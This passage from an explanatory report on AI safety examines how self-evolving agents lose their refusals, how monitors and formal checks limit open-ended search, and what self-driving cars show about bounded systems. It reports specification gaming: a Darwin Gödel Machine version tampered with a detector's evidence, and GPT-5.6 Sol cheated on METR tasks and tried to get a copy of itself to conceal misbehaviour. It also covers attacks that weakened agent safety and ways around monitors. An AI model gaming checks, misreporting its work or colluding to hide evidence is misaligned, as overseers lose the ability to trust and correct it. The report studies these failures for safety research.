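Choosing one answer from three attempts may explain most of that fall. If each attempt independently has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three will be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time. A final step that favours detailed code over refusals would then almost always have some code to select. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the estimate is close to the observed 5.6 per cent. The model may have been as likely to refuse on each attempt as before.

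### What causes the loss

Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on chosen examples, can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless, so Shao and colleagues tested whether self-training weakens them more. They took the correct solutions that the 7B coder model had produced during Absolute Zero training and fine-tuned the original model on them. Fine-tuning lowered the model's rate of safe responses from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, while self-training lowered it to 63.5 per cent.

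Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage than letting the model direct its own practice. The examples were plain coding problems with no harmful content, so this differs from the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. The result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that the main problem is further training that ignores safety, whoever directs it, such as training that rewards only working code and never a refusal to write it.

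The cause is less clear for memory. The coding agent's prompt changed in several ways at once: it became longer, told the agent to learn from past successes and included the notes. Shao and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no notes. To tell whether self-evolution was responsible, they would also need to test one agent given unrelated text of the same length and another given coding advice written by a person. If those agents also refused less often, the cause would be the added context, not the agent's learning.

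Before any self-evolution, the test set-up alone affected how often Qwen2.5-72B refused requests for malicious code. It refused 46.3 per cent of them in the set-up for testing memory and 36.3 per cent in the set-up for testing workflows.

The loss is just as dangerous for someone using the agent whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If long blocks of coding advice weaken refusals, developers should load fewer notes, including notes written by people.

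### A comparison with agents that do not evolve

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The agent is a personal assistant for a fictional user, with linked records such as emails, calendars, health information and finances. Each of the 48 sequences has five tasks from which the agent can learn, followed by five that test its safety. In each sequence, the agent can change only its instructions, only its memory procedures or only its tools. It then takes the safety tests with further changes switched off and is compared with an agent that never changed.

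The failures often come from applying a useful habit in the wrong situation. An agent might learn to combine all the user's records while preparing for a medical appointment, then do the same when an employer asks a question. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The evolved agents completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for agents that had not evolved. The evolved agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none.

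The figure of zero failures for the non-evolving agent is misleading, because the researchers started with tests it had passed and then rewrote them to find cases where only the evolved agent failed. This method is useful for finding weaknesses but doesn't reliably estimate how common they are. Across all 3,435 versions of the tests that the researchers tried, the evolved agents failed 32.2 per cent (1,105) and the non-evolving agents failed 24.3 per cent (833). The true difference may be smaller than these eight or so percentage points, because the search favoured tests that evolved agents would fail.

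The wider set of results also includes cases where learning helped. Only the evolved agent failed in 514 versions, but only the other agent failed in 242.

Pairing the agents strengthens the evidence that self-evolution as a whole caused the extra failures, but as Das and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't identify which change was responsible. Identifying that change would require comparing two agents that differ in only one note or tool. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same instructions would have been safer if a person had written them.

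### Closed societies of agents

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated from people and remain safe at the same time. According to the paper's subtitle, safety is "always vanishing" in such societies.

Their argument is about models that train on samples of their own output. Suppose one in every 1,000 outputs is a particular kind of safe response, such as a refusal to help with a rare poison. If the models generate 1,000 examples for the next round of training, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none will contain this response. The training then does nothing to maintain it, and it may become rarer. If it falls to one in 2,000, the chance that none of the next 1,000 examples will contain it rises to about 61 per cent. Over many rounds, it could disappear.

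This can happen, but the proof doesn't show that it must. Wang and colleagues assume that a response becomes less likely when neither it nor anything similar appears in the training examples. But in a real network, practice at refusing to help with bombs might also preserve refusals about poisons. They also prove that an isolated system cannot gain information about human values, but such a system could still keep the information it has. Their final result is that isolated self-evolution "typically" makes safety worse, which is a weaker claim than the subtitle.

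To preserve safety, people could also save a copy of the original model before closing the system and have it check every later set of training examples. This fits Wang and colleagues' definition of isolation if the copy counts as part of the system, because no new information about human values comes in. They themselves suggest periodic comparisons with the original model as a remedy. The saved copy might miss dangers that nobody foresaw, but it could keep ordinary refusals from disappearing just because they had become rare.

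Their experiment used agents based on Qwen3-8B, which evolved for 20 rounds through either training, which changed their weights, or shared memory. The researchers attacked the agents with prompts designed to break their safety training. In the training version, the average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both versions also became less truthful, and the memory version declined more. But the experiment had no comparison group that received outside feedback, so it cannot show that isolation caused the decline. The starting score of 3.6 also means the attacks were already working well before the agents evolved.

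Wang and colleagues add examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, agents added to an invented religion called Crustafarianism. In another, an agent posted a secret access key, and other agents joined in the joke but also advised people to replace the key. These posts show how agents can encourage one another, but they don't show whether the same agents had behaved more safely before.

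Most agents in use are not isolated, because they get feedback from users, tests or their developers, but that feedback helps only if it contains the right information. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, the agent learned from the customer's high rating to give unreasonable refunds. Behdin and colleagues' argument that continued learning can make a system safer depends on a trustworthy reward signal, which this agent did not have.

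### What reduced the loss

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of change, with these results:

| What they measured | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses after self-training (7B base) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Refusals by the coding agent with notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Refusals with the new workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

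A short round of further training on 1,000 examples that compared safe and unsafe responses recovered most of the safety lost through self-training, but this amounted to only 13 more safe responses on a test of 400 requests. The further training also required outside data, human supervision and more computing power.

The researchers warned the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to make its own decision. This recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points the agent had lost. It still solved 60 per cent of the software problems, so the warning did not measurably reduce its performance on them. The researchers also added an instruction to the workflow's final step to avoid unsafe answers, but this helped only a little.

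The largest improvement came from telling agents to check outside software for dangers before turning it into a tool. Qwen3-235B then refused 69 per cent of the malicious projects, up from 7.28 per cent, so the model could spot many of the problems when asked to look. Measuring the instruction's full effect would also require testing how many harmless projects the model refused.

Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning for risks the agent mentions but does not resolve, such as a plan to include private information. A second model then checks the suspicious cases. On reasoning from Kimi K2.5, this method caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent when it had changed its tools. An agent's reasoning can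 look harmless if the flaw is inside a tool it uses. The method also needs the full reasoning, which was encrypted for Grok 4.3 and available only as short summaries for GPT 5.6 Luna.

Developers who control the training can try to protect safety during each update. In gradient projection, they work out which changes to the weights would make the model less likely to refuse a set of harmful requests, then remove that part of the update. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the best update for coding would raise both by 1, but raising the second would weaken refusals. Projection would raise only the first, so the model would learn less about coding from that update. The method would directly protect only refusals of the kinds of requests in the developers' set. The calculation is accurate only for small changes, so developers would have to repeat it as training went on.

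Another method, sample selection, leaves out the examples that would most damage safety training. A filter for harmful content would not have helped with Absolute Zero, because its examples contained none. Developers would instead have to estimate how each example affects refusals, which takes extra computation. Neither method would help with the coding agent that kept notes, since its weights never changed.

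*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors how far a model's answers drift from its first ones. Its drift score combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the overall distribution of answers, and gives meaning the most weight. The process stops if the score passes a threshold (0.44 in the experiment) or an answer breaks all of its stated constraints.

In one test, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Its quality score rose by 18.3 per cent on code and 16.8 per cent on mathematics, and the model broke none of the constraints on those tasks. On questions about truthfulness, the score rose by only 3.8 per cent and the model broke constraints 170 times, usually by making something up. Constraints on code are easier to check, because a program can test whether code is valid but often can't test whether a claim is true.

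This is weak evidence that the monitoring preserved safety. Sahoo and colleagues expect a model without monitoring to drift more, but they discuss that comparison only in principle. The score also measures how much the model's answers change rather than how harmful they are, so correcting a mistake counts as drift and repeating the same harmful answer does not. The paper reports that the model reached a stable result on 173 of the 189 tasks, which is 91.5 per cent, though it also gives the figure as 27.5 per cent.

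### Whether the decline is necessary

In most of these experiments, nothing in the learning process rewarded safety. Absolute Zero rewarded solved problems, and the coding agent kept strategies that had helped it fix software. Das and colleagues told their agents how well they had completed each task but withheld their safety scores. The results are good evidence that safety often declines when nobody tries to preserve it, but not that it must decline despite efforts to preserve it.

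Some results suggest that agents don't have to become less safe as they learn. Even with misleading records, GPT-5 gave no unsafe responses in the 20 sales and finance cases. But the remedies that Shao and colleagues tried did not fully restore the safety their agents had lost, and none of the four studies followed an agent that kept learning for months without becoming less safe. A better test would compare two groups of agents over many rounds, one given feedback on both its work and its safety, and the other given feedback only on its work.

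The experiments also mostly measure what an agent is willing to do, but external controls limit its actions too. For example, a bank would still enforce a £500 spending limit if the agent refused harmful requests half as often as before.

Newer models may lose less of their safety training, but the evidence is mixed. Shao and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, while Das and colleagues used three newer ones and still found failures in all of them. On the tests selected to expose failures in evolved agents, Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8 per cent, Grok 4.3 failed 40.8 per cent and GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30 per cent. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra. The experiments that changed a model's weights used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the safety training of the leading commercial models would survive the same treatment.

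## Can creative search be kept to acceptable solutions?

Safety training is meant to change what an AI system will do, but further learning can weaken its effect. Developers would depend less on safety training if they let a creative system try anything in isolation and then used only the results that passed a check. How well this works depends on the check. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, but a creative system may find ways to raise a test score without doing the work.

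Some researchers doubt that any check can keep up. They argue from the two conditions that define an open-ended system, novelty and learnability.

### What the definition measures

Hughes and colleagues, who think superhuman AI must be open-ended, illustrate their definition with a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose the student tries to predict what each paper will contain, and we measure the error. These invented values satisfy both of their conditions:

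| Papers the student has read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 to 4 | Already read | 5 | 7 |
| 1 to 5 | Already read | Already read | 6 |

The laboratory's papers show novelty because a student who stops after the first one predicts later ones worse and worse, with errors of 6, 8 and 10. They show learnability because a student who keeps reading predicts any particular paper better. The error on paper 6, for example, falls from 10 to 6. If both patterns continue forever, the laboratory is open-ended for this student.

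But even the student who reads everything finds each new paper harder to predict than the last, with errors of 4, 5 and 6. If the error were instead always one more than the number of papers ahead, the next paper would always have an error of 2, and both conditions would still hold. So the definition doesn't settle whether an overseer who studies every result will keep up with the next one.

What counts as new or learnable also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn anything from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien who knows far more about flight finds nothing new in them. Observers also choose what to predict. A student cares about a paper's method and ignores its font, so a laboratory's papers could keep presenting surprising theories while their layout never changed. This matters for safety because an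 overseer may need to predict only whether a result will do harm.

### From novelty to harm

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are dangerous because they are unpredictable. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Whatever an observer has learned so far, an open-ended system will later produce results that the observer would have considered less likely.
2. The observer therefore cannot foresee those results.
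3. Some of them may be harmful.
4. So the observer cannot know in advance whether the system will stay safe.

Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, most of them harmless, one of which might help somebody create a dangerous biological agent.

The definition supports the first two steps but not the third. A system that composed piano music could satisfy both conditions forever. Even if nobody could predict its thousandth piece, anyone could predict that the piece would not be dangerous.

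Suppose an observer first expects one of 100 equally likely designs, one of which is dangerous, so the risk is 1 per cent. Later the observer expects one of a million equally likely designs, so each design is 10,000 times less likely than before. If 10,000 of the million are dangerous, the risk is still 1 per cent. If only one is dangerous, the risk has fallen to one in a million, and if half are, it has risen to 50 per cent. Novelty is the same in all three cases, so the observer cannot use it to work out whether the risk has risen or fallen.

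Sheth and colleagues partly concede this, writing that misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires some account of human values. They also don't prove that their formal condition for a failed safety assessment will be met. It is met when one result looks acceptably safe and a later one does not. The observer judges both results using what they know at the same moment, so the condition covers only dangers they can already foresee. A discovery that nobody expected to be dangerous, which seems to be what Sheth and colleagues worry about most, would not meet it.

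How dangerous novelty is depends on the system's domain. In chemistry, a search for medicines can come close to poisons, so more novelty may well bring more danger. It also matters whether a result takes effect before anyone examines it. People can reject a harmful molecule they see on a screen, but they can't stop a harmful command that an agent has already run. Sheth and colleagues would accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for science or robotics, and they are mainly concerned with open-ended systems released where failures could be severe or irreversible.

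They have another argument that doesn't rely on novelty alone. People can at least expect a system that pursues a fixed reward to favour behaviour that earns a high reward, whereas an open-ended system may have no such goal. Lacking that goal is a disadvantage, though a fixed reward helps people predict good behaviour only if it rewards the right thing.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues argue that developers of open-ended AI also face a trade-off between the speed at which a system produces results, the novelty of those results, and safety, and that improving any two must make the third worse.

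A laboratory might have a system that designs 1,000 new enzymes a day, but staff who can examine only 100. It could give up speed by slowing the system to 100 designs a day, give up variety by keeping the designs so similar that examining 100 gives a good idea of the rest, or give up oversight by using 900 designs that nobody has examined.

But the laboratory has to choose only because its staff can't examine more than 100 designs. With an automatic test that was as reliable as the staff and could handle 1,000 designs a day, it could keep its speed and novelty without becoming less safe. The trade-off is therefore much milder where checking is easy.

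Sheth and colleagues call the trade-off structural, but they give an example instead of a proof. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities. The example shows that safety can fall behind when a system grows quickly. Sheth and colleagues would need evidence that better screening could not have kept pace to show that safety must fall behind.

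Most of the constraints they suggest would reduce novelty. Developers could confine a search to behaviour close to what they already know is safe, or limit how much more complex each result may be than the last. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary of the paper from one contributor's institute, acknowledges that overly tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes such systems valuable.

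A search can range more widely when there is a good way to check its results. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs in search of new mathematical results, needed about a million attempts to discover a better method of packing items into bins. Sheth and colleagues mention this as an example of how wasteful open-ended search can be. But a computer could run and score every attempt, so the failures used computing power and did no other harm.

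### What the designer wants and what the search rewards

A reliable check can still test for the wrong thing. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels in an open-ended search:

- **The ideal objective** is what the designer hopes the search will produce. It usually includes safety, even if nobody writes that down.
- **Explicit incentives** are what the search actually selects for.
- **Agent incentives** are what the agents it produces go on to pursue, if they can learn and act for themselves.

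Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to intelligence but eventually led to people. People have their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which helped our ancestors survive and have children. These fit the explicit incentive less well now that people live differently. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

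Ecoffet and colleagues think a gap like this was very good in the human case, although AI safety researchers usually regard such gaps as failures. Because people do not organise their lives around having as many children as possible, they can care about justice, love and creative work. On Ecoffet and colleagues' view, "nearly everything of moral worth" comes from people having moved beyond what evolution selected for. Designers of open-ended systems might therefore also want agents to outgrow their incentives.

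However, this judges the outcome by the values of people, who are the agents in the example but the designers of AI. If evolution had had a designer who wanted only reproduction, that designer would have lost control when people invented contraception. Similarly, an AI system that outgrew its incentives as thoroughly as we outgrew ours might come to care about things that mean nothing to us.

One good outcome is also little evidence, since the same incentive produced tapeworms. In Tierra, an early-1990s digital world of self-copying programs, evolution started from a single hand-written program and produced parasites, then parasites of those parasites. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if life's history ran again, human-level intelligence would probably not appear. Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence on how repeatable evolution is too mixed to settle the matter.

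The three levels also help show how much checking results can achieve. A proof has no incentives, so once someone confirms it is correct, it stays correct. But passing a test shows only how an agent behaves in that test, and the agent may pursue something else afterward.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers one of the strongest checks on creative work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated results that solved long-standing problems or made substantial progress on them. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, so a computer could check each step.

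The next release was far larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

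OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error, such as a minus instead of a plus, had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A sign error that breaks an argument cannot pass Lean's check. For the other 58 per cent, people have to rely on the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of those results could be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the release to prove correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI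 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

The same model's results therefore varied widely in reliability, depending on the check they had passed. Its creativity did not prevent reliable results where the check was strong. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

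Formal checking took less time than discovery in at least one important case. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions. According to company figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17.

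But Lean checks only what somebody has written in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes formalisation did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* compares the problem to a bad translation. A person has to check that the definitions in the code mean what the paper says they mean, because Lean can confirm only that the conclusion follows from them. That is usually much less work than checking a whole proof, but it takes an expert.

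Lean also doesn't test whether a result is worth having. Hughes and colleagues warned in 2024 that an open-ended system free to explore all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts on number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one of the 30 had a formal proof. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

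People may not understand a result even when they can trust it. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he would have known whether the theorem was true, but not necessarily why. If later results build on theorems that nobody understands, mathematicians may find it harder to judge where the work is going.

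A correct result can also be harmful. A proof of a fast method for factoring large numbers would undermine much of the encryption that protects bank transfers. Lean would accept the proof because it checks only for errors in logic. Mathematicians would have to decide separately whether to publish it, before anyone released it.

Outsiders also need access to the proof, because even a strong check is useless without it. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company held back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it.

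### Scores that a system can raise without doing the work

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Developers test software on examples, ask users to rate answers, or have another model grade the answers. Each method measures something close to what people want, so a system can score well without doing what they want, which is called specification gaming.

Searching harder can make this worse. Suppose a system writes programs at random to solve an easy problem. Out of every million programs, ten solve it and one passes only because the tests are flawed, so the odds are ten to one that a passing program is a real solution. Now suppose the problem is harder, and only one program in a billion solves it. If false passes are as common as before, a search through a billion programs will find about 1,000 of them for each real solution.

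If the check had no such flaw, the harder problem would just take longer to solve. Real systems don't search at random, and training can make them better at finding good solutions or flaws in the check. But the example shows why a test that works well on easy problems can fail on hard ones, where people most want creative help.

A system can game its objective without human-like intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues cite *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of cases from earlier decades by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues. In one case, a researcher evolved virtual creatures to move quickly. He hoped they would learn to run or crawl, but some evolved tall bodies and picked up speed by falling over.

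Another case is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. A researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The population still became faster, because some organisms evolved not to copy themselves at all under test conditions. They were not aware of being tested; the procedure had removed every fast organism except those that looked slow during the test.

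Similar things have happened in systems that rewrite themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the recent self-evolving systems that Sheth and colleagues mention, is a coding agent that edits its own code. Jenny Zhang and colleagues described it in 2025. It tries each change and measures the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof before making the change. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch from any of them, so a version that scores poorly may still lead to a better one. The language model that writes the code stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

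Zhang and colleagues also tried to use this process to correct a fault. Some versions falsely reported that they had used tools, such as a testing program. The researchers scored new versions on how rarely a detector found such reports. One version achieved a perfect score without fixing the fault, by interfering with the detector's evidence, which the instructions prohibited. The researchers found this out because the archive recorded every change.

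The fault lay more in the check than in self-modification. The system could alter something its own score depended on, whereas a mathematical model cannot alter Lean's rules by writing a clever proof. Developers could have prevented this solution by keeping the detector's evidence out of the agent's reach, but the score would not have measured honesty any better, since a version of the agent could still have learned to make claims that the detector missed.

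Gaming can also make it hard for outsiders to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

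METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task prohibits. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate of the model's ability then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
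| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or overrate it if METR missed some of the cheating. Other test results persuaded METR that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, but those results came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

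The study shows that the problem in the digital-evolution cases has not gone away as systems have become more capable. But GPT-5.6 Sol was doing fixed tasks, so the study doesn't show what an open-ended system would do. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts may also have affected how often the model cheated, so testers can probably prevent some of the cheating with clearer instructions.

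### Making a weak check stronger

Developers can also use creative search to find flaws in a test or monitor before another system exploits them. Hughes and colleagues cite a similar search in Go, where researchers had a program look for ways to beat copies of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The copies played at a superhuman level, but the program found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods are useful for finding weaknesses, but point out that a system can keep changing after the search has ended.

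If developers fix every flaw they find and keep training the model against the improved check, any remaining gaming will be the kind they cannot detect, as happened with the organisms that stayed still during the test. METR raises this concern about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. OpenAI avoids training its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, since that could teach them to hide their intentions.

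If a later model seldom cheated, that could mean it had become more honest or had learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says pre-release tests cannot distinguish the two explanations, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so.

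## Do bounded systems stay safe, and stay bounded?

Driverless taxis are bounded in the ways that supporters of bounded AI recommend. Each one has one task, can take only a few kinds of action and works in conditions its engineers chose. Outsiders can also judge their safety by counting crashes, without deep access to a company's internal systems. The taxis' record is therefore some of the best evidence on how safe a bounded system can be.

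### Crash rates

The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compared their crash rates, whoever was at fault, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
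|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

A journal published an earlier version of this analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

The human figures are partly estimates because police records miss many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

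The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met this standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

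The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but the cars had only two such crashes there.

The comparison in San Francisco also depends heavily on the baseline. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo allowed for unreported crashes and gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90 per cent lower than the human rate in its own analysis and 76 per cent lower in the other. The cars do better by either baseline, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

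Some of the difference in injuries is also due to how many people were in the cars rather than to driving, since nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty.

Neither study can show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, but at the human rate in their data they would have expected only about one, with a one in three chance of seeing none.

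Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can also beat the average driver without being safe, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the average includes old cars. They think comparing these with new vehicles full of expensive sensors mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

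These results apply only to Waymo. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes later closed. Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's rivals, because US rules don't require companies to publish how far their cars drive. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said current data collection was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

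### Failures in unusual conditions

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that combined safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual failures, Infobae reports. Waymo's recalls give this concern some support.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed but kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report.

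The engineers couldn't yet make the cars handle floods, but they could narrow the cars' operating conditions within hours, which is how a bounded domain is supposed to help.

The same approach is less useful for school buses, which share ordinary streets with taxis. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove past. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had finished updating its software by November 2025, and it issued a recall the next month. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations for such violations since March 2026.

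In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. The company then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall while still working on a fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that these incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

A second recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car had a collision. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars.

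Both crash comparisons left out freeways, so their good results are not evidence of how the cars drive there. Expanding a bounded domain generally raises this problem, because a company's evidence comes mostly from the old conditions and the new ones may contain dangers its engineers have not encountered.

The recalls also support part of the case for bounded systems. People noticed the failures, a regulator could order the cars off certain roads, and the company could update or withdraw the whole fleet.

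### An adaptive aircraft and a superhuman Go program

A bounded system can also fail because of the way it adapts. On 15 November 1967, the US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died when his X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight. Its controller could adapt only by changing its gain, which determined how strongly the aircraft's controls responded to a given error. An aircraft needs strong responses in thin air, but they can be dangerous in dense air. The controller was supposed to raise the gain until it detected a slight oscillation, then lower it.

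Several things went wrong before the controller's final failure. An electrical disturbance affected the controls, and Adams probably misread an instrument as the aircraft turned away from its direction of travel. The aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound and came out of it, but the controller then kept it pitching violently up and down. The controller's gain stayed too high as the air became denser, and the forces tore the aircraft apart.

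The controller had no general intelligence and could not rewrite its own code, yet its adaptation of a single setting contributed to a fatal accident when conditions went far outside the usual range. Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky studied the flight again in 2010 and reported that a newer adaptive controller, designed around a mathematical proof of stability, could cope with a similar disturbance in simulation. The accident is therefore better evidence against poorly understood adaptation than against all adaptation.

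Go is a much simpler domain. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and players can only place a stone, pass or resign. KataGo, an open-source program trained mainly by playing against itself, is far better than any person. But Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

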